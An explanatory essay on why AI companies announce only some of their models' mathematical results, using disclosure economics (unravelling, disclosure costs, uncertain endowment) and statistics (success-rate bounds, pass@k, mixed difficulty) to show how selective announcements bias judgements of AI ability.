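# Why AI companies announce only some of their mathematical results, and what that does to judgements of AI ability

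## How a mathematical result from an AI model reaches the public

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic try their models on large numbers of mathematical problems and announce some of the outcomes. Most people hear about these only through the news. In late November, readers of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) could gather from the headline that a model had solved a famous problem, but they had no way to tell whether the company had tried the model on ten famous problems or ten thousand. The proof would be equally good in either case, but a model that solves one problem in ten is far more capable than one that solves one in ten thousand.

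Selective disclosure means choosing which outcomes to make public based on what the outcomes are. Even without any false statements, it can produce reporting bias, the error in an estimate that arises because people report successes more often than failures. It can also lead to an underestimate if a company withholds its best results.

The results are real, and they have come quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates the current era from July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By January 2026 models were solving some of the easier problems among the more than a thousand posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set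 of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once on 6 October. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one of those proofs that a human author would get "an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that they had run the proof through several checking programs and that every step was valid, according to *An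 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

### Some terms

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known published answer, so a problem can be called open even after someone has published a solution. Much of the work on AI and mathematics draws on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023 to catalogue Erdős's questions. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) quote a rule of thumb that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. Solutions can be hard to find because they are scattered over decades of papers. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), list ten problems with published solutions that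 the site had not recorded.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check it step by step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that this works only if somebody has first stated the problem correctly in Lean. On the day the Riemann proof came out, Yates (2026) similarly wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a proof checked in Lean still needs human scrutiny.

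An internal model is one that a company uses but has not released. A public model is one that outsiders can use, free or for payment. The attempted set is all the problems on which someone tried a model, solved or not. The success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, under a stated budget and number of tries, so it cannot be calculated from a list of successes alone.

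### From a problem to an announcement

One of the fullest accounts of the whole path concerns Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. A research agent is a program that lets a model work through many steps by itself. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and they published the count at each stage.

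| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Bloom's site listed the problem as open | 700 |
| Aletheia's built-in verifier passed the answer as possibly correct | 212 |
| Human graders could mark the answer right or wrong | 200 |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 |
| The answer addressed the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| The solution appeared to be new | 5 |

Other teams have selected problems instead of taking a whole list. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an earlier project that began with 2,649 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences and had Gemini pick out 500. The instructions asked for conjectures that were interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". For its own test, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked Bloom for the unsolved Erdős problems that he thought both significant and difficult, and he named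 68. Problems that are not selected do not appear in the results. Even if every result were published, the same model would presumably do much better on the first kind of list than on the second.

Aletheia's verifier, a component that checks answers for mistakes, then discarded 488 of the 700 answers. The DeepMind team had too few experts to evaluate an answer to every problem, so mathematicians probably never saw any correct proof that the verifier wrongly rejected.

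In other cases, people steer the model more closely. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten problems from their own current research, and OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten while still training it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they published "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment" and left out the others. OpenAI wrote that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

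Checking rules out many correct answers as well as wrong ones. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, because the recorded wording contained a mistake or a technical term had two meanings. For eight of the remaining 13, the literature already contained a solution. Feng and colleagues found searching the literature the most arduous part of the project, and they note that a computer check of the proofs would not have helped with it. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to the five DeepMind announced as they read further and showed drafts to outside experts, so a team in more of a hurry would have announced nine.

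A company that waits too long may have nothing new left to announce. While DeepMind was checking its results, other people independently solved several of the same problems. Checking can also miss mistakes. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second First Proof problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after publication. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days of its October 2026 release and repaired fourteen others. They regard such corrections as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

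A team that accepts only formal proofs also misses some correct results. The unit distance argument took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem that no one had yet added to Lean's library. Epoch AI's test counts only Lean proofs, so a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget scores zero.

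Someone then has to write up the result. DeepMind's mathematicians rewrote Aletheia's output, fixed small inaccuracies and promised to post the originals alongside it. Outside mathematicians did this work for the unit distance result. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts that Noga Alon and colleagues posted what they called a "digested, human-verified version" of the counterexample on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Few results are sure to get that much expert attention, and a correct proof may go unpublished if nobody is interested enough to edit it.

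The company's own approval is the hardest step to see from outside. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story, describes a standard review of Google's papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets, and a further review for subjects the company considered sensitive. By April 2025, DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. These reviews and restrictions concern papers about AI. They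 may also apply to mathematical results, since a proof from an unreleased model reveals something about that model, but that is a guess. A company can withhold a result that is correct, new and important, and outsiders have no way of noticing that it is missing.

Some announcements skip most of this path. Anyone outside the company that made a model can post a result as soon as the public model produces it. Erdős problem 333, for example, briefly drew attention on social media because GPT-5.2 Pro had "solved" it. Aletheia had already found the solution in the existing literature, and the DeepMind team corrected the story.

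### What a company can keep back

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Failures are only part of what can go missing. A company can publish an announcement that is accurate in every line and leave out any of these:

- Failed attempts. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems on 1 August 2026, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution.
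- Minor successes. Four mathematicians tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems, and it improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases and equalled it in 36. They published the whole count. Equalling a known answer rarely makes news, although it is informative about ability.
- Major successes, or their content. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, grew out of a survey about a case in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details.
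- The number of tries behind each success. "A few attempts", in the First Proof account, could be three or eight.
- Cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. An average can hide a good deal: Leech and colleagues point out that the most celebrated proof in the release did not come from the standard procedure, and they suspect that it took far more.
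- Prompts, the instructions that people gave the model. The October release covered 372 result families, OpenAI's term for groups of related manuscripts that it counts as one result. Ten of the proofs came with their prompts.
- Human guidance, which covers hints, choice of strategy and selection among outputs while the model works. Without it a reader cannot divide the credit between the model and the people around it.

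The advisory group would also have the company disclose how it came to use AI on that particular problem. Companies already disclose some of this information. In October, OpenAI said it had attempted about 4,000 research problems, a figure that The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) put just under its headline.

### Once, at a rate, or in the product

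"The model can solve open problems" may mean that a model has done it once, that it does it at a certain rate, or that a customer can do it with the product on sale. Each claim needs different evidence, but announcements tend not to distinguish between them.

A single correct proof is enough to show that a model can do something once. The Riemann proof shows this, no matter how many failures went unreported.

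To judge a model's success rate, readers need to know which problems it attempted and with what budget. Epoch AI gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of Bloom's 68 problems, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and the model solved two, or 3%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper on the test, puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI also made many less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once, and the computing cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run alone. The model solved one of the five, problem 548, in one of three attempts, and a company could truthfully have published that proof without mentioning the failed attempts.

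The number of problems "solved at least once" grows with the number of runs. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, which dates from the time of GPT-5, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of several models and found that 165 of 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. No single run in that data scored 57%.

Some published fractions also shouldn't be read as rates. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to treating Aletheia's 13 out of 700 as a rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the system found in the literature, and the count of 700 relies on the website's labels, which nobody had checked one by one.

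The claim about the product has to be tested on what customers can use. OpenAI's First Proof answers came from a model still in training, and its October results came from one it had not released. AlphaEvolve was closed to the public when Quanta Magazine wrote about it. Even when a model is public, its results depend heavily on the software around it. Liu compares GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface at the strongest setting, with Rethlas, an open-source program in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it until no gaps remain. On a problem about algebraic groups, the web version gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes.

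## Economic theory: why a company would announce some results and not others

Economists have worked on a simpler version of this problem since about 1980. A seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, but is free to say nothing. The first papers concluded that sellers of poor products can't pass for average by keeping quiet.

### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but can be as vague as he likes, for instance by promising "at least six". Sensible buyers take that to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. If the seller says nothing, they assume the box is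 empty. So a seller with any apples does best to state the true number.

Economists call this unravelling, because the sellers with the best goods leave the silent group first, followed by the next best. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate this with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer who sees no grade will then expect 2.9, the midpoint of the rest, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grade. Once they do, the employer expects only 2.45 from the silent students, so more of them reveal their grades. This continues until only those at the very bottom have no reason to do so.

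Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to report everything.

In AI mathematics, Grossman's argument works when outsiders know that a company has tried a particular problem. Everyone knew the ten First Proof problems, and OpenAI said that it had tried them all, so a missing answer would have looked like a failure. But outsiders don't know about most attempts. The argument requires that the seller can communicate the facts and anyone can check them, both with almost no effort or expense, and that buyers know the seller has them. Grossman gave examples where each of the first two conditions fails.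 He wrote that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient four years of medical school, whereas a doctor could quickly claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, but nobody could check it.

A proof in operator algebras is more like the ulcer research than the apples, because a stranger can use Lean to confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the theorem matters. Milgrom's version makes the stronger assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but no program can check that a company's list of attempts is complete. Milgrom saw this difficulty and suggested treating the number of pieces of data as something the buyer can't verify, but he left that for later work.

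### When announcing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway when disclosure has a cost. In the simplest version, x is how good a result makes the company's model look, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and c is the cost of announcing the result, measured on the same scale.

1. A company that announces ends up with x − c.
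2. Suppose that companies announce only results above some threshold T. The unannounced results then lie evenly between 0 and T, so a sensible audience values silence at the average, T/2.
3. A company whose result sits exactly at the threshold gains equally from announcing and from silence, so T − c = T/2.
4. Hence T = 2c.

If announcing a result costs 0.1, companies withhold any result worth less than 0.2. A result worth 0.15 would net only 0.05, whereas silence brings in 0.1. The threshold is twice the cost because the audience still assigns some value to a silent company. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company announces anything, because even a perfect result would net 0.5, the same value the audience would assign to a silent company.

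Unlike Grossman's apple buyers, this audience can't assume the worst when a company announces nothing. The company may have failed completely, or it may have a decent result that wasn't worth the trouble of announcing.

### When nobody knows whether there is a result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use, such as forecasts of annual earnings. He argued that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can appear to have no news by staying silent.

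This describes AI mathematics well. If a company hasn't said how its model did on a given problem, it may never have tried the problem, the model may still be working on it, or the model may have failed. Let p be the probability that the company has a result, good or bad, and suppose this time that announcing is free.

1. With probability 1 − p the company has no result. The audience's best guess about its model is then the overall average, 1/2.
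2. With probability p it has one, and it keeps quiet if the result falls below T. This happens with probability pT, and the results it hides average T/2.
3. The audience can't tell the two cases apart, so it values silence at the weighted average: [(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT].
4. A company exactly at the threshold gets T from announcing, so T must equal that average. Multiplying out gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0.
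5. The positive solution is T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

Because all values are equally likely, the threshold is also the share of existing results that the company hides.

| Probability that the company has a result | Threshold, and share of results hidden |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

Even if outsiders are 90% sure that a company has a result, the company can profitably hide about a quarter of the possible outcomes. Together, the two obstacles lead it to hide more than either would alone. With p at 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.52, so the company would hide more than half of its results.

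Anything that tells outsiders which problems a company has tried raises p and makes it harder to hide results. A public challenge does this, and so would a published list of attempts. A total such as OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 does less, because readers can't tell from it whether any particular problem was included. Outside news can also lead a company to release results it had withheld. According to Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, if bad news reaches the market from elsewhere and managers then release information showing that matters are not quite so bad, investors can work out that the managers had been withholding something. Similarly, if a third party published poor test results for an AI company's model, the company might release middling results that it hadn't thought worth announcing before.

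In both calculations, the audience allows for the results a company may be withholding, and its judgement is right on average. In experiments, many readers don't allow for this enough, which makes hiding results more profitable than calculated.

### When the best results go missing

In the theory so far, the company hides its worst results, so anyone who took the announced results as typical would overestimate the AI model. This assumes that the company loses the same amount by announcing any result, an assumption that Smith notes people often criticise. An AI company may well lose more by announcing better results, since competitors learn more about an unreleased model from an astonishing proof than from a routine one.

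Suppose that announcing a result costs nothing up to 0.9 but costs 0.7 above that, because rivals react. Companies then hide the top tenth of results as well as the worst ones. Solving for the lower threshold as before gives about 0.35, so they announce only results between 0.35 and 0.9. Announcing even a perfect result would earn only 0.3, less than the 0.35 from staying silent. The numbers are invented, but Smith's notes credit Alfred Wagenhofer with showing in 1990 that a firm may disclose only moderate values if very good news would provoke someone into acting against it.

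We therefore can't tell from economic theory whether a company's list of successes makes its model look better or worse than it is, because that depends on which costs are large.

### Why a few famous problems do so much

Milgrom's paper has a second result that fits AI announcements better than his first. If the salesman has N pieces of data but the buyer has time to take in only k of them, the salesman reports the k most favourable. He does this even if disclosure is free and the buyer knows how much data he has. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favourable item he was shown.

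An AI company's audience has very limited time. Above its article on OpenAI's October release, The Straits Times printed a short summary that mentions more than 350 findings but names only one, a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Its next point is that the results do not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

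A layman can also gauge the difficulty of a famous problem. An obscure question may have stayed open for 30 years because it is hard or because nobody cared, and only a specialist can tell which. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied its August results, describes them as "a selection" and says that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade and that all ten were of substantial interest to their mathematical communities. These are reasonable grounds for choosing what to announce, but they also favour problems that impress people who can't follow the proofs.

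Claims of this kind are easy to overstate. Scientific American reported that an OpenAI press release on the soficity problem, a question in group theory, seemed to overlook two recent papers that had made progress on it. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told the magazine that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper itself to credit earlier ideas, and he blamed "the big PR machine". He is an outside critic, so his comments aren't first-hand evidence of how OpenAI makes decisions, but anyone can see the difference between the paper and the press release.

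There is better evidence that fame influences which problems companies choose to work on. Two OpenAI researchers who worked on the Olympiad attempt explained their choice to Scientific American. One of them, Hsu, said the contest was well known among AI researchers, including those at OpenAI, which made it inspiring to aim for. Both had taken part in mathematics competitions themselves. Their colleagues' admiration seems to have mattered as much as the public's, and perhaps their memories of competing did too.

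Milgrom's buyer has one advantage over newspaper readers, which is that he knows N, the number of items the salesman had to choose from.

### What an announcement can cost an AI company

Finding a proof can take very little human effort. OpenAI said that almost all of its 372 result families came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counted 722 papers in those families, and each paper needs more attention from an expert than it needed from the person who wrote the prompt. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, on the August results, predicted that human validation would replace discovery as the main bottleneck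 in science. The demand that checking places on expert time is well documented. For example, DeepMind had a shortage of experts in the Erdős project.

Announcing a result risks an embarrassing public mistake, as the corrections to OpenAI's October release show. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Having said this, OpenAI has more to lose from an error. One can only infer whether it has ever held back a proof for fear of a mistake.

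It is also unclear how much a proof reveals about a company's methods. DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers shows that companies worry about telling rivals how their models work. A finished proof reveals much less than a paper on training, and a company can keep most of its method secret by publishing the mathematics without the prompts. But the proof does show that a model can find it, which may encourage rivals. My guess is that the desire for secrecy delays announcements more often than it prevents them.

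*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, notes that the costs of revealing information to rivals fade with time, which gives a firm a reason to wait. Announcing a proof from an unreleased model, for example, would reveal less of interest to rivals if the company waited until customers could use the model.

A company might also hold a result until a product launch, or announce it at another time so that the two don't compete for attention. Mathematics does feature in launches, as when OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) introduced GPT‑5.2 as the company's strongest model yet for mathematical and scientific work. This doesn't show that OpenAI timed any particular proof to suit a launch.

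The October release alarmed many mathematicians, and The Straits Times mentions fears for peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study. OpenAI already knew of such concerns in August, when it announced earlier results and expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on these fields, including the signatories of the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. It published hundreds more results two months later, so if angering mathematicians is a drawback, OpenAI evidently thought the benefits outweighed it.

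### What pushes a company to announce

Mathematicians give credit to whoever publishes first, so waiting to publish is risky, as DeepMind's team found with its Erdős problems. A company can reduce the risk by announcing that results exist and supplying the proofs later, as OpenAI has done. That may secure some credit, but outsiders can't check the results until the proofs appear.

Rivalry between companies probably encourages announcements too, though economists disagree about whether it does so in general. In Smith's account, the effect depends on how competitors respond. If good news about one firm discourages its rivals, the firm gains twice by disclosing it, and unravelling resumes. Smith gives progress in developing a technology as a possible example. If the news shows rivals that a whole approach works, they may invest more, so the firm has a reason to keep quiet. A striking proof could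 discourage rivals or prompt them to invest. Verrecchia reports that some economists found that competition increases disclosure and others that it reduces it, depending on whether the competitors were already in the market.

Investors are another plausible audience. Much of the theory assumes that managers want to raise the firm's value today. Verrecchia regards this assumption as the most difficult problem with the early work, since disclosure may harm the firm later, but he accepts that it makes sense when a firm is about to issue shares. Channel Insider's article on the August results directed readers to a story about OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock market listing. The timing is consistent with an appeal to investors but doesn't show that the listing influenced what OpenAI announced. A company may also announce results to attract talented researchers, who presumably like to work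 at companies that produce famous proofs, but this too is an inference.

Companies themselves state more public-spirited motives. On its GPT-5.2 page, OpenAI writes about accelerating scientific research for everyone's benefit. The same announcement can serve both this aim and commercial ones.

A company with a steady supply of results must also decide when to announce them. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) extended Dye's argument to firms that receive several pieces of news over time, and point out that a manager deciding whether to release one piece must consider what other news may follow. A lab might hold back a modest proof if it expects a stronger model next month, but would publish it now if it feared being overtaken.

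### Ordinary reasons for silence

Companies in other fields have hidden research for bad reasons. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology firms can publish favourable findings and withhold others without committing fraud, because employees sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. One of its examples is a paper by Facebook employees about a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech. Outsiders couldn't know whether Facebook had first tried other measures that didn't appear to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought it probably had, because they knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had failed.

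Outsiders who see a list of AI proofs are in the same position, but companies have less reason to conceal failures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are mostly concerned with evidence that a product harms people, which could lead to regulation or lawsuits. A model's failure to prove a theorem harms nobody, and people expect such failures to be common.

Companies have many ordinary reasons for not reporting failures. Human mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts either. A failed run may be weak evidence about a model's ability, because the budget was too small or someone had stated the problem badly. Many attempts also begin as internal tests. OpenAI says that it evaluates its models on open problems during development, and that it found the unit distance disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. Nobody planned such runs as a study for publication, so a company may not report them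 in full even if it isn't trying to hide failures.

Successes can also go unreported for mundane reasons, such as a shortage of staff time. An expert who spent one day writing up each of 3,000 unsuccessful attempts would need about 12 working years. When experts deal with results in whatever order they can manage, the correct proofs they have not reached may be as good as the published ones, and outsiders will underestimate the model.

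Firms also volunteer bad news more often than these theories predict. Smith mentions a 2020 study that found this in company forecasts, and suggests that managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. OpenAI volunteered that it had attempted about 4,000 problems, which makes its 372 result families look less impressive.

A shortage of staff may explain why a company doesn't publish papers on its failures, because writing up a failure properly takes an expert's time. It is a much weaker explanation for not publishing a list of the problems attempted and which ones the model solved, since the company could compile that almost entirely from its own records. A company that publishes its successes without such a list has probably either not thought of it or decided against it.

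## Statistics: what a list of successes can and cannot show

Most announcements name only the problems a model solved, which *FrontierMath Erdős* describes as "a numerator without a denominator". Anyone could calculate the success rate if the company also listed the problems its model tried and failed to solve.

### Bounds on the success rate

A company tries N problems and announces solutions to s of them. In an invented example, s = 30.

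- If it tried 1,000 problems and announces every success, the success rate is s/N, or 3%.
- If it tried 1,000 problems but may have withheld some successes, 3% is only the minimum. As long as it says nothing about the other 970 problems, the rate could be anything from 3% to 100%. If it confirms that 900 of them defeated the model, the rate must lie between 3% and 10%.
- If outsiders don't know N, the company may have tried 31 problems or 100,000. The list then shows that the rate isn't zero and very little else.

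When N is known, the gap between the lowest and highest possible rates equals the share of problems whose outcomes the company hasn't disclosed. That share is 97% in the first version of the second case and 7% once the company confirms the 900 failures. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that, in general, the range is a single value when every outcome is visible, covers every possible value when none is, and can't be narrowed without extra information or assumptions. The economist Charles Manski argues that researchers should report ranges like these, even though many prefer a single figure. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he calls giving exact answers on weak grounds "incredible certitude".

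Outsiders can sometimes work out an upper limit for N. If the invented company spends about $300 on each problem and can't have spent more than $3 million in total, it tried at most 10,000 problems, so its 30 successes give a success rate of at least 0.3%.

A list of announced successes doesn't show what fraction of the company's successes it includes. Andrews and Kasy (*Identification of and correction for publication bias*, 2017) point out that if every result becomes, say, ten times less likely to be published, the published results still look the same on average. A company that announces all of its 30 successes therefore produces the same kind of list as a company that has 300 and announces a random tenth of them.

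### When news of a success is informative

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be a weak solver, with a 1% chance of solving each problem, or a strong one, with a 10% chance. The company tries the model on n problems and announces that the model has solved at least one.

1. A model with a chance p on each problem fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
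2. It therefore solves at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. Dividing the strong solver's probability by the weak solver's gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the news favours "strong" over "weak".
4. For a reader who starts at 50%, a likelihood ratio of L raises the probability that the model is strong to L/(1 + L).

| Problems tried | Weak solver has a success | Strong solver has a success | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is strong |
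|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.63 | nearly 1 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.993 | nearly 1 | 1.007 | 50.2% |

An announced success is good evidence of a strong solver if 20 problems were tried, but almost no evidence if 500 were, because even the weak solver would almost certainly have solved at least one. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the same formula to scientists who try many analyses and report the best one. By its rule of thumb, a weak solver with a 1% chance on each problem needs to try only about 69 before a success is more likely than not.

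A reader who doesn't know n has to average over the possibilities. If 20 and 500 problems seem equally likely, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the news raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to about 62%.

The number of successes is much more informative than the fact that there was at least one, provided that the reader also knows how many problems the company tried. Over 500 problems, a weak solver would average five successes and a strong one 50, so most readers could tell them apart. But if a company announces 50 successes without saying how many problems it tried, it may have a strong solver that tried 500 or a weak one that tried 5,000.

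Announcing only successes weakens the evidence much less when a weak model would have had almost no chance of succeeding. Suppose a company tries 500 extremely hard problems, and a weak model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving each, while a strong model has a 1% chance. The strong model is then about 2,000 times as likely as the weak one to solve at least one. This is why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is impressive no matter how many other problems Anthropic tried.

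Nobody knows what chance a weak model has of solving a problem. The problem's history is the best guide, but it can mislead. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A company that tries hundreds of famous problems is more likely to come across one of these.

### Repeated tries

A company can also try the same problem many times. If a model has a 5% chance of solving it on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

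*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes three measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single try, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed. For the model above, pass@1 is 5%, pass@20 is 64% and pass^20 is practically zero. A company that says its model "solved" the problem may mean any of these.

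The measures differ a lot in practice. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests AI models on financial auditing, includes results for eight independent runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% success rate on a single run, but it succeeded at least once in eight runs on 87% of tasks and in all eight on only 44%. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same single-run success rates, 29% and 28%, but Gemini succeeded in all eight runs on 18% of tasks, while Kimi's figure rounded to zero.

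Averages can hide the same difference in mathematics. Two hypothetical models tried on the same 100 problems could have the same average score even if one has a small chance of solving each problem and the other always solves the same five and never solves the rest.

| | Scattered model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each problem | 5% on all 100 | 100% on five, 0% on 95 |
| Average number solved in one run | 5 | 5 |
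| Average number solved at least once in 20 runs | 64 | 5 |
| Of five problems solved in the first run, average number solved again in a second | 0.25 | 5 |

After one run, both companies can announce five solved problems, and readers can't tell the models apart. After 20 runs, the scattered model's list is about 13 times as long, although the model still solves only five problems in a typical run. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that with unlimited tries, pass@k becomes the share of problems the model has a nonzero chance of solving.

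The example also shows why the 64% figure shouldn't be applied to a model's average success rate. The steady model averaged 5% too, but trying again didn't improve its results. According to *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), anyone who replaces varied difficulty with its average will overestimate how many tasks repeated tries will cover.

Rerunning the announced problems would help distinguish the two kinds of model. In Epoch AI's extra attempts on its Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 all six times but problem 571 only once in three. A list of solved problems would not show this difference, though the comparison is rough because the budgets and software varied.

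### Mixed difficulty

Suppose a company tries its model on 3,000 fairly easy open problems and 1,000 hard ones, and the model solves 12% of the easy problems and 1% of the hard ones. That makes 360 easy problems and 10 hard ones, or 370 out of 4,000. The overall success rate is 9.25%, which doesn't describe the model's performance on either group.

This does the most harm when a company publishes the overall rate and draws attention to its hardest successes. Readers who see the ten hard proofs next to "9.25%" may conclude that the model solves about one in eleven problems of that kind, when it solves one in a hundred. OpenAI's October totals give a rate of about 9.3% if each of its 372 result families counts as one solved problem out of 4,000. The totals alone don't show whether the rate was much lower on hard problems, as in the invented example.

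The overall rate also depends on who chose the problems. With 1,000 easy problems and 3,000 hard ones, the same model would solve 150, or 3.75%. A rival model that solved 15% of the easy problems and 3% of the hard ones would be better at both, but it would score 6% on this harder mix. If the first company reported 9.25% on its easier mix, the worse model would appear to be ahead. Milletarì and Kundu note that more tries "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

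A company could report each group separately, but someone would have to sort the problems before the model tried them, because a problem can seem easy once a model has solved it.

### How selection can make a model look worse

Suppose a company's model solves 100 of 1,000 problems, but experts have had time to check only 20 of the proofs, and the company announces those 20. A reader who knows that the model tried 1,000 problems will calculate a success rate of 2% instead of 10%.

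*OEIS Open*, which reuses the number-sequence conjectures that DeepMind's team had collected, contains a small real example. That team reported that its system had resolved 44 of 492 conjectures, but the accompanying public files contain only 38 proofs. Counting those proofs would give a success rate of 7.7% instead of 8.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may have an ordinary cause.

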